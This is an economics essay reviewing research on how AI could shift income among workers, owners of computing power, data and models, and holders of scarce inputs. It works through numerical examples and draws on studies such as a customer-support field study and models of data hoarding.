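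At that point a worker's value to an employer is the computing power they save. Suppose there are 100 workers, replacing each one takes 10 units of computing power, and each of those units produces 1 unit of output. Together the workers are equivalent to 1,000 units of computing power. If the economy has another 1,000 units in data centres, it produces 2,000 units of output, and workers receive half. If it has 99,000 units in data centres, it produces 100,000, and workers receive 1%. Each worker earns 10 in both cases. People who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, because firms would otherwise automate their jobs.

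Labour's share of income therefore tends to zero even though wages do not. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. Together they could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy can't pay the group less than that. His comparison is with an economy that has no automation. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their commentary on the paper, *Discussion*, doubt that workers would also gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

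Restrepo acknowledges another gap in the argument. A zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for land and materials. In that case, only the combined income from labour, land and other scarce inputs is sure to rise, and a worker who owns no land could be worse off.

It could also take a very long time for labour's share to approach zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together performed about 10^21 a second in 2023. Even at the lower figure, 8 billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of those computers. Thompson and colleagues question whether computing power will grow fast enough to overtake human brains, since the components on chips are approaching the size of atoms and can't keep shrinking as they used to.

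In Restrepo's model, most income ends up with the owners of computing power. The know-how earns nothing because everyone can use it, like the oral rehydration recipe. The model doesn't explain what computing power costs to supply, so we can't tell from it whether the owners earn a rent. They could receive nearly all of the economy's income even if each chip earned only a normal return, provided they owned enough chips. Machine owners can therefore take a large share of income even when machines are cheap. Income moves to the owners of knowledge only if knowledge limits what the machines can produce.

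*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the long run. In its model, firms can always build more machines, so capital keeps earning its usual return and all the gains from AI go to workers. The conclusion differs because AI in this model takes over only cognitive work, and production still needs people for everything else.

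They expect capital owners to gain over a few years, because building machines takes time. In the most extreme of their three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. The paper, published by the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. It also groups chips with all other capital and assumes perfect competition in the market for final goods, so it can't show whether AI companies would collect any of the 15 percentage points labour loses as economic rent.

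### Inputs that nobody can make more of

In the basic model of Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, machines take over simple tasks before complex ones, and the tasks are complements. Wages can rise forever if enough tasks always remain too complex for machines. This hopeful result disappears when they add an input in fixed supply. They call it M, for minerals or matter. Once machines have taken over enough tasks to substitute for workers, output is

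Y = A(K + L)^α M^(1−α),

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. A worker and a machine then earn the same amount, and adding more of either reduces it, because each has less of M to work with.

For example, let α be 0.9 and let A, L and M all equal 1. The table shows what happens when the number of machines rises from 9 to 99.

| Machines | Output | Wage | Labour share | Machine owners' share | Income of M's owners |
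|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.9 | 0.72 | 9% | 81% | 0.8 |
| 99 | 63.1 | 0.57 | 0.9% | 89% | 6.3 |

Output and the income of M's owners both grow eightfold, while the wage falls by about a fifth. Investors stop adding machines once the return drops to the lowest level savers will accept. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25 years, even though there are always some tasks machines can't do.

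M's owners always get 10% of output, because this production function has an elasticity of substitution of 1 between M and everything else. If the elasticity were below 1, as it was between ordinary production and B in the third-input model, the owners' share would grow as machines became more plentiful. The same argument could apply to knowledge, but only if knowledge stayed nearly fixed while the number of machines grew.

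Korinek and Suh suggest that knowledge might not stay scarce once machines are cheap. In another version of their model, machines also do research, so more machines produce more knowledge. This raises the earnings of every input, including labour, and wages can start rising again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect fixed inputs such as minerals to eventually limit both research and production.

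One view is that a shortage of computing power is temporary. When AI suddenly becomes able to do many new tasks, there are too few chips to do them all, so chips earn very high returns. Investors build more chips, and wages fall while these compete with workers for the same tasks. Once machines have taken over those tasks completely, wages recover and the return on chips falls to match that on other capital. This adjustment may take many years, so chipmakers' high profits today don't show that computing power will stay scarce.

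### Goods that people value because a person made them

Restrepo assumes that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch. A patient might prefer a human therapist to a comparable AI, but perhaps not to an AI that was always available, never tired and as good as the best therapists. Thompson and colleagues object that no amount of computing power could replace an athlete, because spectators care about human struggle and achievement.

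Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that customers' preference for services provided by people could keep many people in work. The essay starts with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. As food became cheaper, people spent a smaller share of their income on it and more on other things. Imas expects AI to lower the price of goods that machines can make, and spending to move to what the essay calls the relational sector, where customers value the person who provides the service. This sector includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and the arts.

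Part of the evidence is what rich people buy. In 2022 the highest-earning fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the lowest-earning fifth, and the gap was wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Other evidence comes from experiments in which Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but of an AI-generated print by only 21%. The bids suggest that buyers don't see AI art as truly unique. They are weaker evidence of how much people would spend on human work in total, or whether they would pay extra for a human nurse.

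Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, but expects it to remain substantial. Imas also accepts that land, energy and computing power may take a lot of income.

The case for a high labour share can be made stronger than that. Writing for the research group Forethought, Trammell gives a simple example in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). A person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

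where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of goods that need a human, such as live concerts. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people at most 1, so this person hardly seems devoted to human work. But prices depend on what one more unit adds. With L fixed at 1, another unit of human work always adds 0.37. Another machine-made good adds 3.7 when K is 1, but only 0.07 when K is 5 and 0.0005 when K is 10. Labour's share of spending rises from 9% to 52% and then to 99%.

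Trammell nevertheless thinks that labour's share will probably approach zero, mainly because the example has only one kind of machine-made good. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly all their money on songs. Instead, people invented new goods to buy, such as cars and smartphones. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation now account for 1.1% of GDP, and wages in that sector for less than 0.6%. AI could invent new goods even faster.

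Human work also competes with machines for people's time. A concert takes an evening, and if machines offer much better ways to spend it, some people wouldn't go even if the ticket were free. Other things will be scarce too. Trammell lists several rivals to human work, including natural beaches, historical artefacts and goods protected by patents or trade secrets. Owners of exclusive knowledge could therefore profit from the same scarcity that is supposed to protect workers.

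Imas replies that the essay is about which sectors will grow in rich countries, not about the distant limit, and that the relational sector is much larger than the arts. The job categories the essay counts as relational employ nearly 50 million Americans. Whether these jobs support the argument depends on why customers pay for them. Parents may pay a teacher because they want a person to teach their children, or because until recently nothing else could. Trammell thinks the second reason explains most of labour's historically high share of income, and AI could remove that reason.

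In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell also disputes the evidence from rich households. He argues that these households show how people spend extra money when the choice of goods stays the same. A medieval lord with 40 times the average income spent far more on human service than a modern American with the same purchasing power, because the American has other things to buy.

Imas can be right about the long run only if people keep wanting more human service as they get richer, even when new machine-made goods compete for their money and time. They must also be able to tell when a person has provided it. Korinek and Suh mention the possibility of a robot priest that makes deliberate mistakes to pass as human. Trammell's forecast depends on people either accepting machines in most human roles or continuing to find new machine-made goods that they prefer. The historical evidence on new goods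 supports Trammell, but nobody has yet lived in an economy where machines could do everything else, so we can't tell from it how people would choose there.

Governments could also keep human labour scarce by reserving some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these nostalgic jobs, and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep rising even after machines could do all the work. The loss of output is small at first, but in their simulation a government that limited automation to maximise wage growth would eventually give up almost all the output the economy could have produced.

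### Free copies and the price of a model

In the theories of Ide and Talamàs, Garicano and Restrepo, nobody earns a rent by owning an AI model, because every firm can use the same AI. Suppose instead that one company owns the model in the 80% example, computing power is scarce, and a free model that needs the same computing power solves 70% of problems. Firms using the free model will pay up to 0.7 for a unit of computing power, so the company can charge at most 0.1 for the use of its own model before customers switch to the free one.

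The better model earns a rent as Ricardo's better land does, but Ricardo's land could not be copied. If someone releases a free model that also solves 80% of problems, the fee falls to zero, even though the knowledge is as useful as before. The extra 0.1 then goes to the owners of computing power while it is scarce, or to the owners of problems once it is plentiful. If there were no other model, the company could charge nearly 0.8, because computing power would have no other use in the example.

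Who gets paid for a model that is easy to copy therefore depends on what limits its use. If the limit is secrecy, the law or the cost of training a rival, the model's owner can charge for it. If the limit is computing power, the owners of the chips get the money instead. So premise 2 could be true even if premise 3 is false. More than one input can be scarce at once, and showing that each is scarce would take different evidence.

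| Scarce input | Who receives the income | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in models and data | Owners of models or data that rivals can't match | Fees that more than cover the cost of developing and running a model, and fall when a free equivalent appears |
| Computing power | Owners of chips and data centres | High rental prices for chips that last through years of heavy construction, whichever models run on them |
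| Tasks | Companies that control customers, contracts or licences | Idle computing power, while companies with customers keep the savings from AI as profit |
| Human time that AI can't do without | Workers, including less skilled ones | Rising pay in jobs where AI does better than people on tests but can't work alone |
| Work that people value because a human did it | Carers, teachers and performers, or perhaps only a few stars | Households spending a growing part of their income on human services when equally good machine services are cheaper |
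| Land, energy and minerals | Owners of land and natural resources | Rents and resource prices that keep rising relative to wages and the prices of machines |

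## How knowledge moves from workers into code, data and models

Premise 3 depends on whether companies can embed their workers' knowledge in data, code and AI models. Suppose the company in the boiler example wants to keep its best technician's skill at diagnosing faults. That skill could be held in four places, and different people could take it from each.

| Where the knowledge is | Example | Who can take it away |
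|---|---|---|
| In a person | A technician who can hear that a pump is about to fail | The technician, by changing jobs |
| In a document | A repair manual | Anyone who copies it, unless secrecy or the law stops them |
| In an organisation's routines | The way dispatchers, technicians and parts suppliers work together | Nobody alone; a rival would have to hire much of the team or buy the company |
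| In model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training | A model that has learned from a million repair visits | Anyone who gets hold of the file, but not customers who only send it questions |

Knowledge is non-rival, so the technician still has it after the company embeds a copy in a model. But the technician can no longer ask for as much money. The company used to have to match outside offers or lose the skill, but with a good enough model it can hire a novice instead.

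A model also gives the company more control than a manual does. Customers have to read a manual to use it, so they learn what it contains, but a company can let them use a model for years without showing them the weights.

### Local knowledge and tacit knowledge

The classic argument that knowledge will stay with individuals comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek opposed proposals for a planning board that would set prices and production targets for a whole economy. Such a board would need what Hayek called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge that a vessel is about to sail half empty. Nobody can gather millions of such facts before they go out of date, so Hayek concluded that the people who have them should make the decisions.

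In 1966, the philosopher Michael Polanyi described a different obstacle: people know more than they can tell. We can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how in enough detail for a stranger to do it. Hayek's shipper could pass on the news about the vessel in one sentence, but an experienced technician couldn't pass on the ability to hear a failing pump just by explaining it.

Ordinary computers were enough to overcome part of Hayek's obstacle. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, give the example of Mrs. Fields, an American chain of cookie shops. In the 1980s its headquarters used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples, based on live forecasts of customer numbers. Co-founder Debbi Fields said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." The retailer Walmart began linking its shops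 to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each shop would stock.

Tacit knowledge was harder to embed in ordinary software, because programmers have to write explicit instructions. Machine learning finds patterns in examples instead, so a model trained on repair records could learn to make a diagnosis that no technician can explain.

Some of the knowledge in AI models never belonged to workers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention patterns that no person could have found by hand, such as those that predict protein structures or reveal fraudulent payments. People also have knowledge that companies can't yet embed in code or models, and they still do better than machines at folding laundry, reading a customer's expression and handling rare cases with little data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this list to shrink.

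### Who should own the café

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a model of property rights to work out who should own a business's assets once local knowledge can move. In one example, a chain has a headquarters and two café managers. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify that effort. The parties split the proceeds afterwards, and each gets a larger share if it could have operated without the others. The manager's effort therefore depends on who owns the café.

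As long as the knowledge can't leave the manager, the surplus (the value of output minus the cost of everyone's effort) is higher if managers own their cafés. A manager who owns the café could run it alone if negotiations failed, and so keeps more of what extra effort brings in. If headquarters owns it, the manager doesn't have that option and makes less effort. Owning the café doesn't make headquarters try harder, because the café is useless to it without the manager's knowledge.

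This changes once headquarters can copy the knowledge into its own systems and own it together with the cafés. The best arrangement then depends on two numbers:

- The coordination gain, λ, compares the value of a manager's extra effort when headquarters directs both cafés together with its value when they have only one café to work with. A λ of 2 means that coordination doubles it.
- Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of that one-café value that the manager could produce without headquarters.

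To split the proceeds, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the Shapley value, a rule that imagines the parties joining in every possible order and pays each the average of what it adds. In half of the orders, the manager joins before headquarters and has to work alone. In a sixth, the manager joins headquarters before the other manager does. In the remaining third, the manager joins last, which gives the same incentive whoever owns the cafés. Leaving that part out, and setting the one-café value of extra effort to 1, the manager's incentive is

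λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés

1/6 + α/2 if the managers own them.

Multiplying both by six shows that central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive when

λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager can do little alone (α = 0.1), central ownership does better when the coordination gain, λ, is above 1.3. If α is 0.5, λ has to be above 2.5, so a gain of 2 is enough at the lower level of autonomy but not at the higher one.

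The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because headquarters makes an effort too, and owning the cafés always strengthens its incentive. With α at 0.5 and λ at 2, managers would try less hard under central ownership, but the extra effort from headquarters might still make the surplus larger.

Headquarters also has to be able to use the knowledge it collects. If a chain has N similar cafés and headquarters can coordinate only K of them, the condition becomes

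λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For ten cafés and an α of 0.1, λ has to exceed about 2.2 if headquarters can coordinate five of them, but only 1.1 if AI lets it coordinate all ten.

A larger surplus doesn't have to leave the manager worse off. In the model, the parties choose the owner together at the start, so headquarters could offer to buy the manager out. But an employer that already records every order and conversation may see no reason to pay. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that workers may lose bargaining power as control moves to the centre, and may then have less reason to invest in their own skills.

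### Knowledge can also flow outwards

In reply, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI could also spread control more widely. People at headquarters also have tacit knowledge. In a franchise, they know about marketing and supply chains, while the manual already covers much of the local shop's work. If AI gave everyone the skills of headquarters, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and might not need to belong to one.

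Goldfarb also expects AI to let one person do work that used to take a department. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. Access may also spread fast, since 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by late 2024. Goldfarb points out that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why more powerful AI would spread less widely.

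Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could also flow from headquarters to local managers, and that this could make independent businesses viable where they weren't before. They argue that central ownership would still be better where λ is high and α is low, because someone has to coordinate the cafés. But coordination doesn't always require ownership. Goldfarb points to Amazon's marketplace and the online-shop service Shopify, which provide logistics, payments and analytics to millions of small sellers who make their own business decisions.

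This is mainly a disagreement about the size of firms, and premise 3 could be true either way. Suppose a restaurant owner leaves a franchise and rents an AI model that provides the same marketing advice. The franchise company loses its fee, and the knowledge is now in the model.

Pooling everyone's knowledge in one system may also make some of it worse. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues) compares AI systems that each learn from one area or topic with a single system that learns from everyone. In their model, replacing the specialised systems with the single one makes people learn less accurately about at least one thing. A chain that relied on a single model for all its cafés could lose some of the local detail that Hayek thought important.

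### What a support model learned from the best agents

The most direct evidence that a company can copy tacit knowledge from one worker to another comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. An outside AI company supplied a tool that suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

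The AI company built the tool on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it further on past chats labelled with outcomes such as whether the agent had solved the problem. The company gave extra weight to chats by the best agents, which helped the model learn skills that are hard to write down, such as when to ask another question and how to calm an angry customer.

Agents got the tool at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, and 1,636 of them eventually had it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's performance after they got the tool with changes over the same months among agents without it. Managers decided who got it first, so the main comparison wasn't randomised, but a small pilot that chose agents at random gave similar results.

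| Agents | Change in problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| All agents with the tool | +15% |
| Least skilled fifth | +36% |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change |

Novices also improved faster with the tool. After two months in the job, they did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. But the most skilled agents solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

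These results are what we would expect if the tool passed the best agents' habits on to the other agents. Less skilled agents' wording also became more like that of highly skilled agents, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive because the topics of the chats may also have changed. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also interprets the earlier results as consistent with the spread of good agents' practices. But some of the gain could have come from the links to technical documents, which would have helped novices even if the model had learned nothing from experts.

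The novices learned some of the knowledge themselves. When the tool broke down, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely from the start. These estimates are imprecise because breakdowns were rare. Those agents could take what they had learned to another employer, so the company didn't control all of the knowledge.

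We don't know whether the company paid its experts for the habits that the tool spread, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay. Agents generally earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour, and managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of take-home pay. These bonuses were based on an agent's own work, so experts earned nothing extra when novices used their phrases. The experts didn't become more productive either, so they had little chance of earning a larger bonus by using the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may need to start paying people for contributing to training.

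Novices may have earned larger bonuses for a while, but managers warned that companies commonly raise the targets when too many agents meet them. By a rough calculation in the study, the software company could have answered the same number of questions with 12% fewer working hours. It had to pay the AI company for the tool, so the two companies presumably shared the saving. The study doesn't show how they divided it or whether any of it reached customers.

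### Competing with code from the past

Over several generations, embedded knowledge could pile up and compete with the people who produce more of it. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015), in *Robots Are Us*, study this in a model where code means software and any other rules or methods that help turn inputs into output. The stock of code is

code today = δ × code a generation ago + new code,

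where δ is the fraction of old code that is still useful. If none of it lasts, maintaining a stock of 100 takes 100 units of new code in each generation. If 70% lasts, it takes only 30. Old code does the same job as new code, so coders compete with everything that earlier coders left behind. The paper's example is Junior, a chess program that can beat any human. Nobody needs to pay a programmer to write another program for that purpose.

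In the model, code and physical capital produce goods, while people produce services that machines can't. One simulation starts with code that lasts a single generation and then raises δ from 0 to 0.7. At first coders do well, because they can sell code that will stay useful for longer, and wages throughout the economy rise by 7.6%. As old code accumulates, companies need fewer coders, and many of them move into services, which pushes down pay there too. Wages end up 24.8% below where they began. Labour's share of income falls from 75% to 57.5%, and more goes to the owners of old code.

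The economy can end up poorer than before the improvement. Young people pay for investment out of their wages, so lower wages reduce investment. If they save a fifth of their income in this simulation, physical capital shrinks by 65% and national income ends up 4.2% lower. If they save 85%, national income ends up 16.8% higher.

Cheap code makes physical capital scarce here, contrary to premise 1, and the interest rate more than doubles. Each remaining machine earns more, but there are so many fewer machines that physical capital's share of income still falls. Income therefore moves from both workers and machine owners to the owners of embedded knowledge.

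A δ of 0.7 may be too high, because one generation in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, which means companies would replace only about 1% of their code each year. Benzell and colleagues say the real rate is unclear. American tax rules spread the cost of software over 3 to 15 years, depending on how a company acquires it, yet some older nuclear reactors still use programs more than 50 years old. Laurence Kotlikoff, one of the paper's co-authors, says in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* that one journal after another rejected the paper as too conjectural.

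Benzell and colleagues find that making old code free can make matters worse, even though it might seem to remedy the loss of workers' income to the code's owners. They add companies that can enter the market by paying a fixed cost, and compare three rules for old code. The table shows the long-run effects of the same rise in δ under each rule.

| Rule for old code | Welfare of workers who can code | Welfare of other workers | Number of companies |
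|---|---|---|---|
| Private, and only one company can use it at a time | +6.5% | +6.5% | −11.3% |
| Private, but the owner can license it to every company | +11.5% | +11.5% | −20.8% |
| Free for every company after one generation | −9.7% | +8.0% | +43.4% |

When code is free, coders can't sell the right to use it in the future, so they earn less from writing it. Companies also have so much free code that additional code is worth less to them. In this simulation, coders' wages fall by 23.4%, and because coders then save less, the economy has less physical capital. Other workers gain, but Benzell and colleagues say it is easy to choose assumptions under which both groups lose.

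The case for private code depends on new companies being able to enter the market, which in the economic model keeps the value of new code from falling. If a few companies controlled the market, code could lose value as it accumulated, and private code might not protect workers either. The case also depends on coders owning the code they write and being able to sell it, as they do in the economic model. A support agent whose chats train an AI model may have no rights to sell, so stronger property rights could benefit only the companies.

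### Fewer reasons to learn

Even a company that has put everything its workers know into code, data and models will need new knowledge when products, laws or diseases change. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) argue that AI could reduce the supply of new knowledge. They distinguish general knowledge, which many people can use, from knowledge of one person's situation. A doctor needs to know both how a disease works and what is wrong with a particular patient, and the second is worth little without the first.

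People often produce both kinds of knowledge at once, but mainly to deal with their own situation. For example, a programmer investigates a rare bug to get a system working again. Posting the solution on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, mostly helps strangers. If an AI agent fixes the bug, the programmer has less reason to investigate, and nobody writes up the solution. Each programmer may be better off that day, but everyone gradually loses a source of general knowledge.

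In the model, X measures how accurate general knowledge is. Each period people add new information, and then the world changes, which makes some of what they know out of date:

1/(next period's X) = 1/(X + new information) + change.

Suppose X, the stock of general knowledge, and new information are both 1 and change is 0.5. The right-hand side is ½ + ½ = 1, so X stays at 1. If AI advice halves the amount of new information, X falls to 0.86 in the next period and would eventually settle at 0.78 if new information stayed at that level. But X falls further, because general knowledge makes it worthwhile for people to learn about their own situations, and they put less effort into learning when there is less of it.

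How far general knowledge falls depends on how strongly people's effort responds to rewards. If a 1% drop in the reward for learning reduces effort by less than 4%, general knowledge shrinks but settles at a lower level. If effort drops by more than 4%, there is a tipping point below which general knowledge disappears. If AI advice becomes accurate enough, general knowledge disappears whatever its starting level. Better advice therefore makes people better off only up to a point.

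*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds, although the main result of Acemoglu and colleagues' model depends on it. It also disputes the model's assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in one version, because AI can make real discoveries where a computer can check the answer, as in formal proofs. In that version, general knowledge never disappears completely, but more accurate advice still reduces it unless AI can fully replace human discovery. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises the model for having no overlap between generations and argues that adding overlap would change the results about stability.

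Some evidence suggests that people are sharing less knowledge. Activity on Stack Overflow has fallen, and Acemoglu and colleagues say the evidence strongly indicates that generative AI is the reason. The MIT Stone Center's summary of their work, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), more cautiously calls the evidence on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia suggestive. Less sharing doesn't prove that people are learning less, since they may be learning from AI in private.

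In the customer-support study, novices learned faster with the tool and retained some of what they learned. But the best agents came to follow its suggestions more often, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that these agents will come up with fewer new solutions for later versions of the model to learn from, although they saw no decline in the tool during the study. A company that replaced its novices with AI would also lose the people who might have become its next experts.

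If new knowledge becomes scarce, the people who can still produce it should be able to charge more, at least until a company builds what they find into its code, data or models. Companies with private records of how people solve problems could also gain. Anyone, including an AI company's competitors, can read a solution that a programmer posts on Stack Overflow, but if the programmer solves the problem in a conversation with an AI model, the AI company may have the only record.

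## Data: who controls it and what it earns

According to Premise 4, the owners of data and AI models can keep others from using them and can charge more than they cost to supply. Whether this is true of data depends on the kind of data. AI companies train their models on text that anyone can read on the web, works they license from publishers, examples they pay experts to write, and records that businesses keep of their operations and users.

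| Kind of data | Who can exclude others, and how | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Websites, by requiring a login or blocking automated copying | Plentiful for general text, scarcer for one site's specialist discussions |
| Licensed works | Authors and publishers, through copyright and contracts | Another publisher's work, or possibly a bought copy |
| A firm's own records | The firm, through secrecy, technical access and contracts | Records of similar firms, if they will share them |
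| Examples written to order | Whoever paid for them, through contracts and secrecy | Examples from other experts, or machine-made ones that a computer can check |

### The price of one copy

An AI company needs only a program to copy a public website, but the owner can stop this by making readers log in. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that the discussion site Reddit planned to test a login-only mode from the last quarter of 2026, partly to keep AI companies from copying its content. A login doesn't remove the copies AI companies have already made, so it may hurt a new company more than one that copied the site earlier.

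Copyright gives authors only limited control over AI training, because it covers the wording of a book but not the facts and ideas in it. In June 2025, American judge William Alsup ruled that the AI company Anthropic could train its model Claude on copyrighted books under fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) explains that he also approved of Anthropic buying printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. But he found that downloading and keeping pirated copies was an infringement.

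If other courts agree with the ruling, an AI company that can't get a licence for a book can buy one copy instead, so the author can't charge much more than the shop price for a licence. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and similar cases against OpenAI, Meta and Google continue.

News publishers are in a stronger position because old articles can't answer questions about current events. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, finds that training rights are becoming a smaller part of what publishers sell, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026) reports that deals now commonly let AI companies draw on articles when answering users' questions.

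These licences don't necessarily give an AI company knowledge that its rivals lack. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, licensed its current and archived news to OpenAI in 2024 (OpenAI, *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp*) and has since sold a licence to Meta too. An exclusive deal would keep the data from rivals, and the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* lists exclusive data partnerships among the risks to competition.

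### Private records and examples written to order

The boiler company's repair records are easier to protect than a book because outsiders never see them, so the company doesn't need copyright as long as it keeps them secret. If it uses them to adapt somebody else's AI model, it can usually keep them from that supplier too. Garicano and Saa-Requejo note in *Three theses on AI value capture* that such data stays with the corporate customer and that contracts usually bar AI companies from training on it. Premise 4 therefore looks strongest for records that belong to hospitals, insurers and manufacturers, and these firms may be the ones to profit.

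Writing training examples to order is closer to ordinary labour. Suppose an AI company pays a tax accountant to write 200 hard questions with worked answers. The company owns the text and can keep it secret, but the accountant still has the know-how and, unless the contract forbids it, can write similar questions for a competitor. Other accountants can write them too, and this competition keeps the fee close to what they could earn elsewhere, except in subjects that very few people understand. A rival AI company can therefore get equivalent examples by spending a similar amount, even if it never sees the originals.

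AI models can also generate training data. A model can attempt a million mathematical proofs or small programs and keep the ones that pass an automatic check, which replaces some of the experts' time with computing power. This works less well when answers are hard to check, and generated text can't show which pumps failed last winter. Generated data therefore competes more with the accountant's expertise than with the boiler company's records.

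### Why firms hoard data

A firm could sell copies of its data and still have the originals. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, explain that it might refuse because selling the data helps competitors overtake it. In their example, every mile a self-driving car covers produces data that can make later cars safer. Tesla could learn from Uber's trips as well as its own, so the economy gains most when many firms share their data.

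Data may be easier to protect than ideas. Engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs, whereas a firm can encrypt a large dataset and monitor who uses it.

In the paper's numerical example, a firm that sold all its data would face a 20% yearly risk of losing its market to a newcomer. The table compares outcomes under different owners of the data with the best possible outcome. Welfare counts both consumption and privacy.

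| Arrangement | Data shared with other firms | Firms displaced each year | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible outcome | 56% | 6.4% | 100% |
| Consumers own the data | 49% | 4.8% | 99.5% |
| Firms own the data | 13% | 0.3% | 92.5% |
| The law bans data sales | 0% | 0% | 39.6% |

Consumers lose nothing when one car company replaces another, so they sell their data to every firm and hold some back only to protect their privacy. Firms use all the data they have on their own customers, which is more than customers would like, and sell little of it. Jones and Tonetti stress that the numbers are illustrative, and firms would share much more if selling data hardly increased their risk of being replaced.

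Firms that hoard data are far less likely to lose their markets, which is the kind of protection premise 4 requires. But in this example, hoarding barely changes workers' share of income. Under Jones and Tonetti's formulas, production workers receive 79.8% of output if consumers own the data and 79.7% if firms do. Consumers who own their data can sell it for about 4.8% of GDP, but firms expect this and charge them about 4.8% more for goods. Consumers are still better off owning the data, because its wider use makes the economy more productive and raises consumption by about 10%.

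The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre, objects that one firm's data may be useless to another. If Tesla's systems are so unusual that they can't learn from Uber's trips, the economy loses nothing when Uber keeps that data to itself. A newcomer with equally unusual systems would then have to find its own customers before it could collect any data.

### From customers to data to better products

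In *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026), firms use data to make forecasts, for example of what people will buy. Better forecasts lead to better products, which bring in more sales, and every sale produces more data. A firm with little data makes poor products, sells few of them and so collects little more data. It may have to sell at a loss for a while to get more. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it became highly profitable. They similarly explain free apps as a trade of services for data.

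If this loop kept its strength, the first firm to build up a lead could keep it. Farboodi and Veldkamp find that diminishing returns win in the long run, because a forecast can't be better than perfect and some events are impossible to predict. In their model, the average squared error of a forecast is

error = 1/Ω + u,

where Ω measures how precise the firm's knowledge is and u is the part that no data can predict. Suppose u is 0.5. Raising Ω from 1 to 2 cuts the error from 1.5 to 1. Raising it from 2 to 4 cuts it only to 0.75, and it can never go below 0.5.

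Data also goes out of date. In the simplest case, it follows the same formula as general knowledge in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model. If change is 0.1 and firms collect nothing new, a firm with an Ω of 1 loses 9% of its knowledge in a period, while a firm with an Ω of 10 loses half. The leader therefore needs a large flow of new data just to keep its knowledge at the same level. The speed depends on the subject. Consumers' tastes may change slowly, but yesterday's stock exchange orders are soon of little use.

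Returns to data also seem to diminish strongly in image recognition. Jones and Tonetti averaged five estimates and found that doubling the number of training images cuts the error rate by roughly 6%. At that rate, halving the error would take nearly 5,000 times as many images. A rival with half the leader's data would be only slightly behind, although a small difference in errors can matter a great deal in a self-driving car. In the Google study they used, they found no sign that the gains stop.

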